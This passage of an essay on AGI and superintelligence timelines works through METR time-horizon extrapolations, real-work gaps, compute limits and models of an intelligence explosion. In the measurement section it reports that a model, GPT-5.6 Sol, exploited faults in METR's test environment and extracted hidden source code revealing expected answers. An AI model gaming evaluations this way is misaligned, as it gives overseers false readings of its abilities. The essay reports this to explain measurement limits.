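Underestimating progress on FrontierMath is weaker evidence than it seems that a forecaster's AGI timeline is too long. AI companies can train most effectively on tasks that a computer can score, and benchmarks consist of such tasks. An analysis by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. A panelist could therefore have badly underestimated scores on mathematics tests and still be right that AI will need another fifteen years before it can run a department.

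Most forecasters also expected AI to have had little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, reports that this was correct. This is little evidence for late AGI dates, because someone who expected AGI in 2028 and someone who expected it in 2050 could both have predicted an ordinary economy in 2026. Slow adoption could also delay the economic effects of fast AI progress for some time.

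The benchmark results somewhat favour forecasters who expected AGI early, because they correctly predicted faster progress. How much forecasters who expected it later should revise their dates depends on their reasons. Someone who chose 2050 because she doubted that AI could do original research should move her date much earlier after the mathematics results. She should revise it much less if her doubts were about robotics or AI's ability to run a project for a year.

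### Adjusting a forecast and its width

A workable rule is to shorten only the part of the wait for AGI that the surprising evidence measures. Suppose a researcher in mid-2025 expected AGI in fifteen years, and the capabilities she was tracking have since arrived twice as fast as she expected. Halving the whole wait would move her date from mid-2040 to the end of 2032. But if she had allowed half of the fifteen years for technical ability and half for reliability on long projects, where she has seen no surprise, she should halve only the first part. The wait would then be 11.25 years, and her date would move to autumn 2036.

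The same caution applies to the people she listens to. On AI capabilities over the next year or two, the AI Futures Project has earned more weight than superforecasters, and so have company leaders if their dates are pushed back. Their advantage is smaller on AGI dates, because none of those forecasts has come true. Anthropic's prediction of extremely capable systems by early 2027 can be checked soon, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected it to have clearly failed by the middle of that year.

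It is reasonable for a forecaster to revise her date in both directions. If she knew that next year's evidence would move it earlier, she should have moved it already. The danger is becoming too confident between revisions. In August 2026, three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date for the automated coder, and he became slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that unconscious bias may have made them agree. Within three months, METR estimated a speed-up in AI progress that, according to Lifland and colleagues, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance. Brendan Halstead, by contrast, had become less confident than his model in August. It gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, and he lowered this to 60% to allow for errors he could not identify.

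The size of past revisions gives a rough minimum for how wide a forecast's range should be. Suppose a forecaster's central date shifts by about two years in a typical year, roughly as Lifland's has, in a direction she can't predict. Independent shifts partly cancel, so over nine years they add up to about 2 × √9, or six years. If her central date in December 2026 is the end of 2035, she should give about a one in three chance that AGI arrives before the end of 2029 or after the end of 2041. She should put more of that probability on the later dates, because a delay can be any length.

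## Deriving a date from trends, and what could delay it

A researcher can work out a date without relying on other people's judgement. She needs a measure of AI ability that has grown steadily, its growth rate, and the level at which it would matter. Most people who attempt this start from METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project, quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

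### How METR measures a time horizon

METR proposed the measure, which rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where the organisation posts its results, the procedure has four steps:

1. METR assembles a set of tasks, currently 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can score the result.
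2. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the successful times. It estimates the rest.
3. The model attempts each task six times, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, running from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

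In symbols, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × log2(h ÷ t)))

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and the 80% horizon 3.1 hours, which makes *b* about 0.58. The same curve crosses 99% at only about four minutes. METR publishes no 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, so the four minutes is only an illustration of how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises.

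The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it for the length of time an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours, always solved about a third of the tasks close to that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

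The parts of a long task also have to depend on one another. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

### From a horizon to a date

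If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant interval, the date at which it reaches a target is

date = start + doubling time × log2(target ÷ current horizon)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings still needed. A common target is 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. Getting there from 16 hours takes a 125-fold increase in the horizon, or 6.97 doublings.

The doubling time is harder to settle. In January METR (2026) gave three: 196.5 days for the whole period since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. A forecaster who thinks the recent pace will last uses about 89 days, and one who expects a return to the long-run average uses about seven months. Four months lies between them. These are the results, counting from March 2026:

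| Doubling time | 50% success, from 16 hours (6.97 doublings) | 80% success, from 3.1 hours (9.33 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 months: November 2027 | 27 months: June 2028 |
| 4 months | 28 months: July 2028 | 37 months: April 2029 |
| 7 months | 49 months: April 2030 | 65 months: August 2031 |

Every date in the table falls before 2032, four years or more before the ten-to-fifteen-year window opens.

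The formula's result is more sensitive to the doubling time than to the current horizon or the target. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. That thirteenfold range is only 3.7 doublings, or 15 months at four months each. Raising the target from one working year to three adds about six months. But if the doubling time is eight months instead of four, the whole wait doubles.

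By the same formula, the doubling time from March 2026 would have to average more than 27 months, about four times the long-run average, for AI to reach 50% success on year-long tasks only after 2041. Anyone who expects AGI after 2041 must either expect a drastic slowdown or think that year-long software tasks are still a long way from AGI.

### How good the measurements are

METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using in the spring. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. Of the 31 tasks that were eight hours or longer, METR had timed people on only five. The calculation therefore starts at the limit of what METR could measure.

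Cheating has made time horizons at the upper end even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model METR had run on the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its estimated horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated those runs, and METR considered none of the estimates reliable.

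The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the two sets of models largely overlapped. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 dropped by 57% and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which steepened the line between them. Lee warns that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artifact.

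On 20 November METR published results from a harder set of tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's news article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal takes both figures from the news site The Information, and adds that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Going from 40 hours to 2,000 takes 5.64 doublings. Counting from the day of publication, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in July 2028 if it doubles every 3.6 months, or in March 2030 if it doubles every seven months. Both dates are within about a month of the corresponding dates in the table, so the newer data barely change the range.

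A different index gives a similar rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score, and the 80% horizon has historically doubled with about every five points gained. The Russian trade article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that Epoch AI puts progress at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 a year since August 2025. Those rates imply doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months. The check is only partly independent, because the five-point rule was fitted to METR's data.

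### The AI Futures Project's model

Assuming a constant doubling time extends the trend without explaining it. The AI Futures Project tries to model the causes. It starts with "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Its forecasters use past models to estimate how much extra effective compute accompanied each doubling of the time horizon. They then choose the horizon at which an AI would count as an automated coder, project the growth of computing power and research staff, and calculate when effective compute would reach the level needed for that horizon.

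Unlike the simple formula, the method includes a feedback loop. As AI takes over more of the coding, research speeds up and training methods improve faster, though a shortage of computing power for experiments limits the gain. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast this year as before, and that AI's help with research may explain some 80% of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). Later stages of the model add "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running.

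Doublings can also become easier. A worker who can manage a six-month project may need few new skills to manage a twelve-month one. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last. The 6.97 doublings then take about 21 months instead of 28, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last instead, the 6.97 doublings take about 38 months.

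METR found that a steady exponential fitted its data on models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. That counts against assuming an acceleration without further evidence, although a trend that accelerates only at long horizons would still have looked exponential at the time.

Because nobody knows the right inputs, the AI Futures Project gives each one a range, draws values at random from the ranges, and runs the model thousands of times to produce a probability distribution over dates. A METR researcher has since published a simplified version, listed in METR's February progress report (METR, 2026). The distribution's reliability depends on the ranges, and forecasters must set several of them by judgement, including the most important one, the length of task an automated coder must be able to handle.

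### Tidy tasks and real work

METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate every job. Its tasks come with clear instructions and results that a computer can score, and the people it times are new to each problem. Most jobs involve other people, changing goals, and years of background knowledge. An agent also performed substantially worse when METR's researchers judged its work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

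*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the investor and author Ramez Naam, estimates how much shorter agents' time horizons are on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI and Google have both published their agents' success rates on work assigned by their own staff. From these, Naam derives 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. His OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

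If the gap stays at 33-fold, it delays the date by five doublings, which is 20 months if each doubling takes four months, or about three years if each takes seven. Part of the gap may also come from how people count hours. A specialist who knows the code can finish some METR tasks up to ten times faster than the programmers METR hires. This doesn't mean AI will be able to do a year of specialist work any sooner, but a forecaster who set a demanding target in METR's hours may already have allowed for some of the gap.

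Naam believes the gap is widening, and if it keeps doing so, the delay is much longer. The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allow a rough check. Between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's two points gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, so it doubled about every five months. But the October curve is flatter, so the 80% horizon grew by only about 30% in those seven months, a rate that would double it every 19 months. If both trends continue, the 50% horizon reaches 2,000 hours in late 2030 and the 80% horizon does so in about 2046.

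A curve fitted to two points is unreliable, and the 80% horizon lies far below the task lengths those points cover. OpenAI also cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. If they now delegate harder work, the success rates understate the progress. Still, Naam used more detailed data and also found the 80% horizon growing much more slowly than in METR's trend.

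Whether 50% or 80% is the right standard depends on how easily someone can tell a good result from a bad one. For a program with thorough tests, a 50% success rate is nearly as useful as 80%, since a company can run the agent five times and keep a version that passes. For a research plan or a legal strategy, someone has to read all five versions and may still pick the wrong one.

Results on work of the second kind are still poor but improving. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, and its staff thought none of them good enough to use. The best came from Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which METR rated "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own office, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two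 with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. At OpenAI, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

The recent acceleration may not extend to such work either. Epoch AI found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. For forecasts about management or law, there is more reason to use the seven-month doubling time than the 89-day one, though even the seven-month figure comes from software tasks. If the gap between tidy and real work stays constant, it delays AGI by about three years at most, but if it keeps widening at the rate of the past few months, it could delay AGI past 2041.

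### Slower growth in compute and money

Time horizons have lengthened while AI companies multiplied their spending on computing power, which they can't keep doing indefinitely. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If they are right, progress should slow when spending grows more slowly.

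The cheap gains from reinforcement learning may already be running out. Companies have relied heavily on this method since late 2024. A model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a training budget, a company can spend 50 times more on it and raise the total by only about half. Another 50-fold increase would then multiply the total budget by about 17. Toby Ord has also argued that this kind of training is very inefficient, because a model may work for hours on a problem and learn from it only whether the final answer was right.

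Companies have other ways to make progress, however. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, added little at OpenAI in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has brought large gains since GPT-5.3. He bases this on a graph of how well each model predicts text it hasn't seen. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI concedes that it had little unseen text to test on. Todd counts four drivers of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer, and better software around them. He expected all four to keep working through 2028, and so far they have.

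Lack of money might slow the growth in computing power before physical limits do. In 2024 Epoch AI studied the supply of electricity, chips and data and concluded that by 2030 companies could probably train a model using about 10,000 times the computing power used to train GPT-4. After that, growth would depend on building power stations and chip factories much faster than anyone has so far.

To turn a slowdown into a date, suppose that the computing power for training now quadruples every year, and that from January 2027 it only doubles every two years. That is a quarter of the earlier rate. If the time horizon slows in proportion, its doubling time goes from 4 months to 16:

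| Doubling time from January 2027 | Year-long tasks at 50% success | Year-long tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (no slowdown) | July 2028 | April 2029 |
| 12 months | Mid-2031 | End of 2033 |
| 16 months | Early 2033 | Spring 2036 |
| 24 months | Early 2036 | End of 2040 |

A slowdown that begins in 2030 instead would come too late to delay the 50% target, and the 80% target too, if the horizon doubles every four months until then. So slower growth in computing power, on its own, delays year-long software tasks by a few years. It delays them past 2041 only if progress drops almost immediately to less than a sixth of its current speed.

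### Abilities that current models may lack

Longer time horizons won't lead to AGI if it requires an ability that doesn't improve along with scores on software tasks. The ability people mention most often is continual learning. An employee gets better at her job every month, while a language model's underlying knowledge stays fixed after training, and it loses whatever it picks up during a task unless somebody writes it down for the next one.

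Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI would take about another decade, partly because of gaps like these. Two months later, he described how new coding agents had transformed his profession, as Twyman recounts in *Daily AI Report from D.C.* The agents' coding ability doesn't settle whether they can learn on the job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers learning on the job the main missing piece, but his median date for AI that learns on the job as well as a human, in any white-collar work, is 2032, according to Forethought.

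A longer delay could arise because, as Ord points out, even a superintelligent system would start out without work experience. He told Wiblin that to run Apple, it would need to know the company's culture and have built up trust there. Developers could shorten the delay by pooling what thousands of copies learn, using simulations, or collecting more data from workplaces. But some lessons come only from living through events such as a recession, and extra copies don't make those events happen sooner. Ord's range for the delay is six months to twenty years, so it could be brief or push the date well past 2041.

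A more radical objection is that language models are the wrong starting point. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks human-level AI needs systems that learn how the physical world behaves, and he says models trained mainly on text can't learn this. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks fail on problems too unlike their training data and need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning.

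Many researchers shared these doubts in 2025, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about the method, not the date, so the 76% would include a respondent who thought AGI required a new idea but expected somebody to find it by 2030. The meaning of "current approaches" also shifts, since companies have changed how they train models several times in the past few years.

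The mathematics results have weakened the broadest version of the objection. Todd recalls that when Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make this kind of progress in mathematics, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Ord was impressed by an earlier result, in which AI disproved one of Paul Erdős's conjectures by linking two areas that nobody had known to be related. But he points out that proving a statement is only part of mathematics. Nobody could have asked an AI to prove the theorems of information theory before Claude Shannon invented the field, because the concepts in them didn't exist.

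Ord thinks much depends on whether AI can reach very advanced levels through many small improvements or needs rare, original ideas. A METR test gives some evidence of how current systems do once the easy improvements are gone. It used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training further. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. AI was better value than human researchers only up to a certain budget, which ranged from zero to $3,300 depending on the model. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable but many weren't very original. Newer models might do better. OpenAI's staff still think they choose promising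 research directions better than AI does, although one of them was not at all sure this would last.

Trends can't be used to predict when somebody will have a new idea, but a simple model shows how much the date of AGI could depend on how many new ideas it needs and how hard they are to find. Suppose AGI needs one idea that nobody has had yet, and each year from 2027 brings a 10% chance of finding it. The chance that it is still missing at the end of 2041 is 0.9^15, or 21%. At 5% a year, it is 46%. If AGI needs two such ideas, found one after the other, each with a 10% chance a year, the chance that at least one is still missing is 55%.

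Those percentages are guesses, and tens of thousands of researchers with enormous budgets may find ideas faster than the field used to. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates only from 2017. Still, of the possible delays, missing ideas are the most likely to postpone AGI past 2041 without any slowdown in spending or test scores. The present methods may be enough, in which case missing ideas would cause no delay.

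### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a different reason to expect delay in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings, machines and jobs around it. They argue that new AI methods must first become reliable products, and that people and organisations must then change their habits. Each step can only happen so fast, and both are slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

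As a forecast about the economy, this could easily put the full effects of AI after 2041. It matters much less for definitions of AGI that ignore adoption, such as the Summit survey's, because an AI doctor could be possible twenty years before a hospital uses one. Slow adoption also doesn't protect anyone from a dangerous system inside an AI company.

One part of their argument does affect capability. If AI can learn some jobs only by doing them, then slow adoption also slows the learning, because AI gains no experience from a hospital that doesn't use it. This is close to Ord's point about apprenticeships. It applies most strongly to work where mistakes are serious and simulations are poor, and least to AI research, which AI companies can automate internally without waiting for customers to adopt AI.

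So the argument could push the automation of most jobs past 2041 while barely changing the expected date of a superhuman AI researcher. According to Forethought, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. He could keep that forecast even if AI took over most AI research in 2035, provided that work in the rest of the economy depends on experience that research can't replace.

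### Adding the delays together

The delays can combine. An 80% success rate on year-long tasks is 12.9 doublings away from Naam's 16 minutes on real work in October 2026. Doublings every four months would reach it in early 2031, every seven months in spring 2034, and every twelve months in the second half of 2039. If each doubling takes over fourteen months, the date falls after 2041. A gap between tests and real work, combined with a slowdown that would add only a few years by itself, is enough to move the date into the ten-to-fifteen-year window or beyond it.

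The seven-month case is perhaps the most natural route to the ten-to-fifteen-year window. In that case, AI could reliably do a year's software work by spring 2034, but it might still have to learn other kinds of work and gain experience in them. AGI arrives between 2036 and 2041 if that takes between about two and seven and a half years, and before 2036 if it takes less.

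## Estimating how soon superintelligence would follow AGI

Forecasts and trends can give a date for AGI, but the deadline for safety research may be the arrival of superintelligence. Superintelligence could follow AGI by years or months, depending mostly on what happens once AI does AI research.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Ord (2026) quotes the passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and spells out a step that Good left implicit, that each new machine designs the next.

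Good started with a machine already superior to everyone. Most people who make the argument today start with AI that only matches human researchers, and they rely on numbers to make up the difference. Their argument has four premises:

1. AGI can do AI research.
2. A company can run a very large number of copies, each working faster than a person.
3. The copies' discoveries make the next AI better at research, or cheaper to run, so that the company can run more of it.
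4. Discoveries don't get harder so quickly that this cancels the gain.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, since AI research is cognitive work. On the second, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading company's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power to run than today's models. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers. The third premise is strongest for software. A company can put a better model to work almost immediately, but it has to wait years for factories to produce a better chip. Most of the debate is therefore about a software-only explosion, in which the stock of chips stays the same.

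Good didn't state the fourth premise, and it is the most doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites his "unquestionably" as an example of assuming that full automation is enough for an explosion. In farming, drug development and computer hardware, steady progress has needed more and more researchers as the easy discoveries ran out. If AI research is similar, millions of new researchers might produce a burst of progress that then fades.

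### A model of the feedback loop

The standard way to make this precise comes from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Let *A* be software efficiency, which doubles when a company can get the same performance from half the computing power, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then

growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

where *k* is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent β sets how much harder each further improvement is to find.

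While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies hire. After full automation, every doubling of *A* lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* rises in step with *A*. Putting *A* in place of *L* gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is greater than 1. (Ord uses the letter *r* for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

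If β = 0.5 and r = 1.3, then λ = 0.65. After *A* doubles, keeping progress at the same pace requires 70% more research labour, because 2^(1/1.3) is about 1.7. The doubling supplies 100% more, and the surplus makes each doubling take 0.90 times as long as the one before. Any number of doublings therefore takes, in total, at most about ten times as long as the first. With r = 0.7, keeping pace would require about 170% more labour, but the doubling would still supply only 100% more, so each doubling would take 1.11 times as long as the one before.

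*A* measures efficiency, so the model strictly describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour. Ord points out that there is still no model of an explosion in intelligence itself. He treats the efficiency version as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter and would presumably do so whenever that gave better results.

### Why the process stops short of infinity

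With r = 1.3, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field believes this would happen. Software probably has a maximum efficiency, and growth that looks explosive at first would level off as software approached that limit. Some limits are close. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. A kernel that already uses 50% of the chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

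Ord adds a limit that most models leave out, the time an AI takes to build a better one, which he calls the generation time. No matter how large the improvements are, the curve can't reach infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Training a leading model can now take three months or more. Companies can avoid part of that wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how far this can go.

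Growth can still be faster than any exponential if each generation of AI takes the same time to develop, so a fixed generation time gives planners little reassurance. If superintelligence were four generations after AGI and each generation took three months, takeoff would last a year.

### Estimates of r

When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, because the growth rate of *A* stays constant only if the gain from extra research effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency is tripling every year. They estimate that research staff and computing power for experiments have also been roughly tripling, so their r is 1, which is the threshold.

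Small changes in the data move r to either side of 1. By one estimate, efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year in pretraining at the largest scale. By another, it grows tenfold a year across the whole development process. If research effort triples each year, r is about 0.8 using the first estimate and 2.1 using the second.

Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, used historical data on AI progress to get central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson also argued in 2025 that returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation. Their paper and its sequel by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. A 2024 survey by Besiroglu, Ho and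 Ege Erdil found it possible that r exceeds 1, but the evidence was imperfect and differed across fields. Since several of these estimates share authors or data, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

They also describe human research teams growing at an ordinary rate, and r might be much lower for millions of AI researchers who start at almost the same time. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Phil Trammell argues that limits on doing research in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI does all of the research.

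### From acceleration to a length of time

Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed within Epoch AI's range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

How long a takeoff lasts also depends on how fast it begins. When a company adds millions of AI researchers to its thousands of human ones, research may jump to several times its old pace even before better AI speeds it up further. Davidson and Houlden therefore include the initial speed-up as a separate input to their model, alongside the distance to the limits of software, the diminishing returns to parallel labour, and r.

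The next table shows how long software would take to become about a thousand times more efficient (ten doublings). It uses the model above with β = 0.5 and assumes that efficiency was tripling every year before automation.

| r | No initial jump | Research jumps to 5 times its old pace | Research jumps to 10 times its old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 11 years | 27 months | 13 months |
| 1.0 | 6.3 years | 15 months | 8 months |
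| 1.3 | 3.9 years | 9 months | 5 months |
| 1.9 | 1.9 years | 5 months | 2 months |

Whether r exceeds 1, the main point of debate, is a poor guide to whether a takeoff would last less than a year. Progress that continually slows down (r = 0.7) covers the distance in 13 months after a tenfold jump, while progress that continually speeds up (r = 1.3) takes almost four years without one.

The thousandfold gain is only a stand-in, because nobody knows how much more efficient software would have to become to turn AGI into superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how scores rise with efficiency implies that a thousandfold gain, or about ten doublings, would add about 45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that equals a little over three years of ordinary progress, which may or may not be enough to reach superintelligence.

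### The compute objection

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If AI labour multiplies while the supply of chips stays the same, the added AI researchers may spend their time waiting to run experiments. This is the main objection to a software-only intelligence explosion, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) formalises it.

They replace *L* in the growth equation with a combination of labour and research compute. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one can take the place of the other. Here are their conditions for explosive growth, translated into λ, β and r:

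| How labour and compute combine | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Labour can replace compute (σ > 1) | r > 1 |
| In between (σ = 1) | r > 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of compute in research |
| Each needs the other (σ < 1) | β < 0: ideas get easier to find as software improves |

If compute and labour have equal weight in the middle row, r has to exceed 2, which is more than any of Epoch AI's central estimates. Whitfill and Wu think the condition in the last row is fairly implausible, because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

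To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that labour's share of spending fell. That suggests the two are substitutes, and the estimate for σ is 2.58. But perhaps researchers need a certain number of experiments close to the size of the best current models, and those experiments became more expensive as the models grew. Rerunning the analysis on this assumption gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

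So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, and the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its R&D compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimates of σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed much over the decade, both estimates could be far off.

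People who reject the objection reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments. They choose more promising ideas, design tests more carefully, and try things on small models before large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's analysis, a researcher who can learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many experiments, but this one-off gain doesn't change any of the conditions in the table. To escape the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at using small models to predict results for large ones. Chan and colleagues think this continued improvement is plausible, because researchers can already predict some results from very small models, but they also note that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

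Even a real bottleneck might allow a rapid takeoff. If labour and compute count equally at the start, an unlimited supply of AI researchers could at most double the total research effort with σ = 0.5, but could raise it 16-fold with σ = 0.8. If λ is 0.65, a 16-fold rise makes progress about six times faster at first, after which it slows as ideas get harder to find. Five doublings of efficiency would then take about 17 months instead of 38, which is much faster but not an explosion.

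Another version of the objection is that a company with a fixed number of chips might discover better algorithms but be unable to exploit them in training, because many past improvements have helped mainly in large models. But those improvements came while companies were buying more chips every year, so their researchers had good reason to look for algorithms that suited large models. AI researchers with a fixed supply might look for and find a different kind.

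### Tasks that people still have to do

The model assumes full automation, which will probably come in stages. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves that if people still have to do some of the research tasks, research capacity has a ceiling, however much computing power goes to the rest:

maximum capacity = L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here *L* is human labour, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ, which is below 1, measures how far extra work on some tasks can make up for too little work on others. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is about ten times what the human researchers could do alone when σ is close to zero, and a hundred times when σ is 0.5. At 99% automation, the two ceilings are 100 times and 10,000 times. The remaining human tasks prevent an explosion in the strict sense, but research could become many times faster before those tasks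 limit it.

Cunningham and colleagues expect partial automation to produce "growth spurts". If two processes each account for half of a model's running cost, and AI can improve only the first, then even eliminating the first one's cost would only double overall efficiency. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI learned to improve the second process too.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

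Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how strong the feedback is now, while AI does only part of the research. By their figures, doubling software efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 4.5 points. With r = 1, progress sustains its own acceleration only if those 4.5 points roughly double research effort, or add about 15% more research per point.

To estimate the actual gain per point, they compared two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, well under 15%. The true figure is probably lower, since Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their gain.

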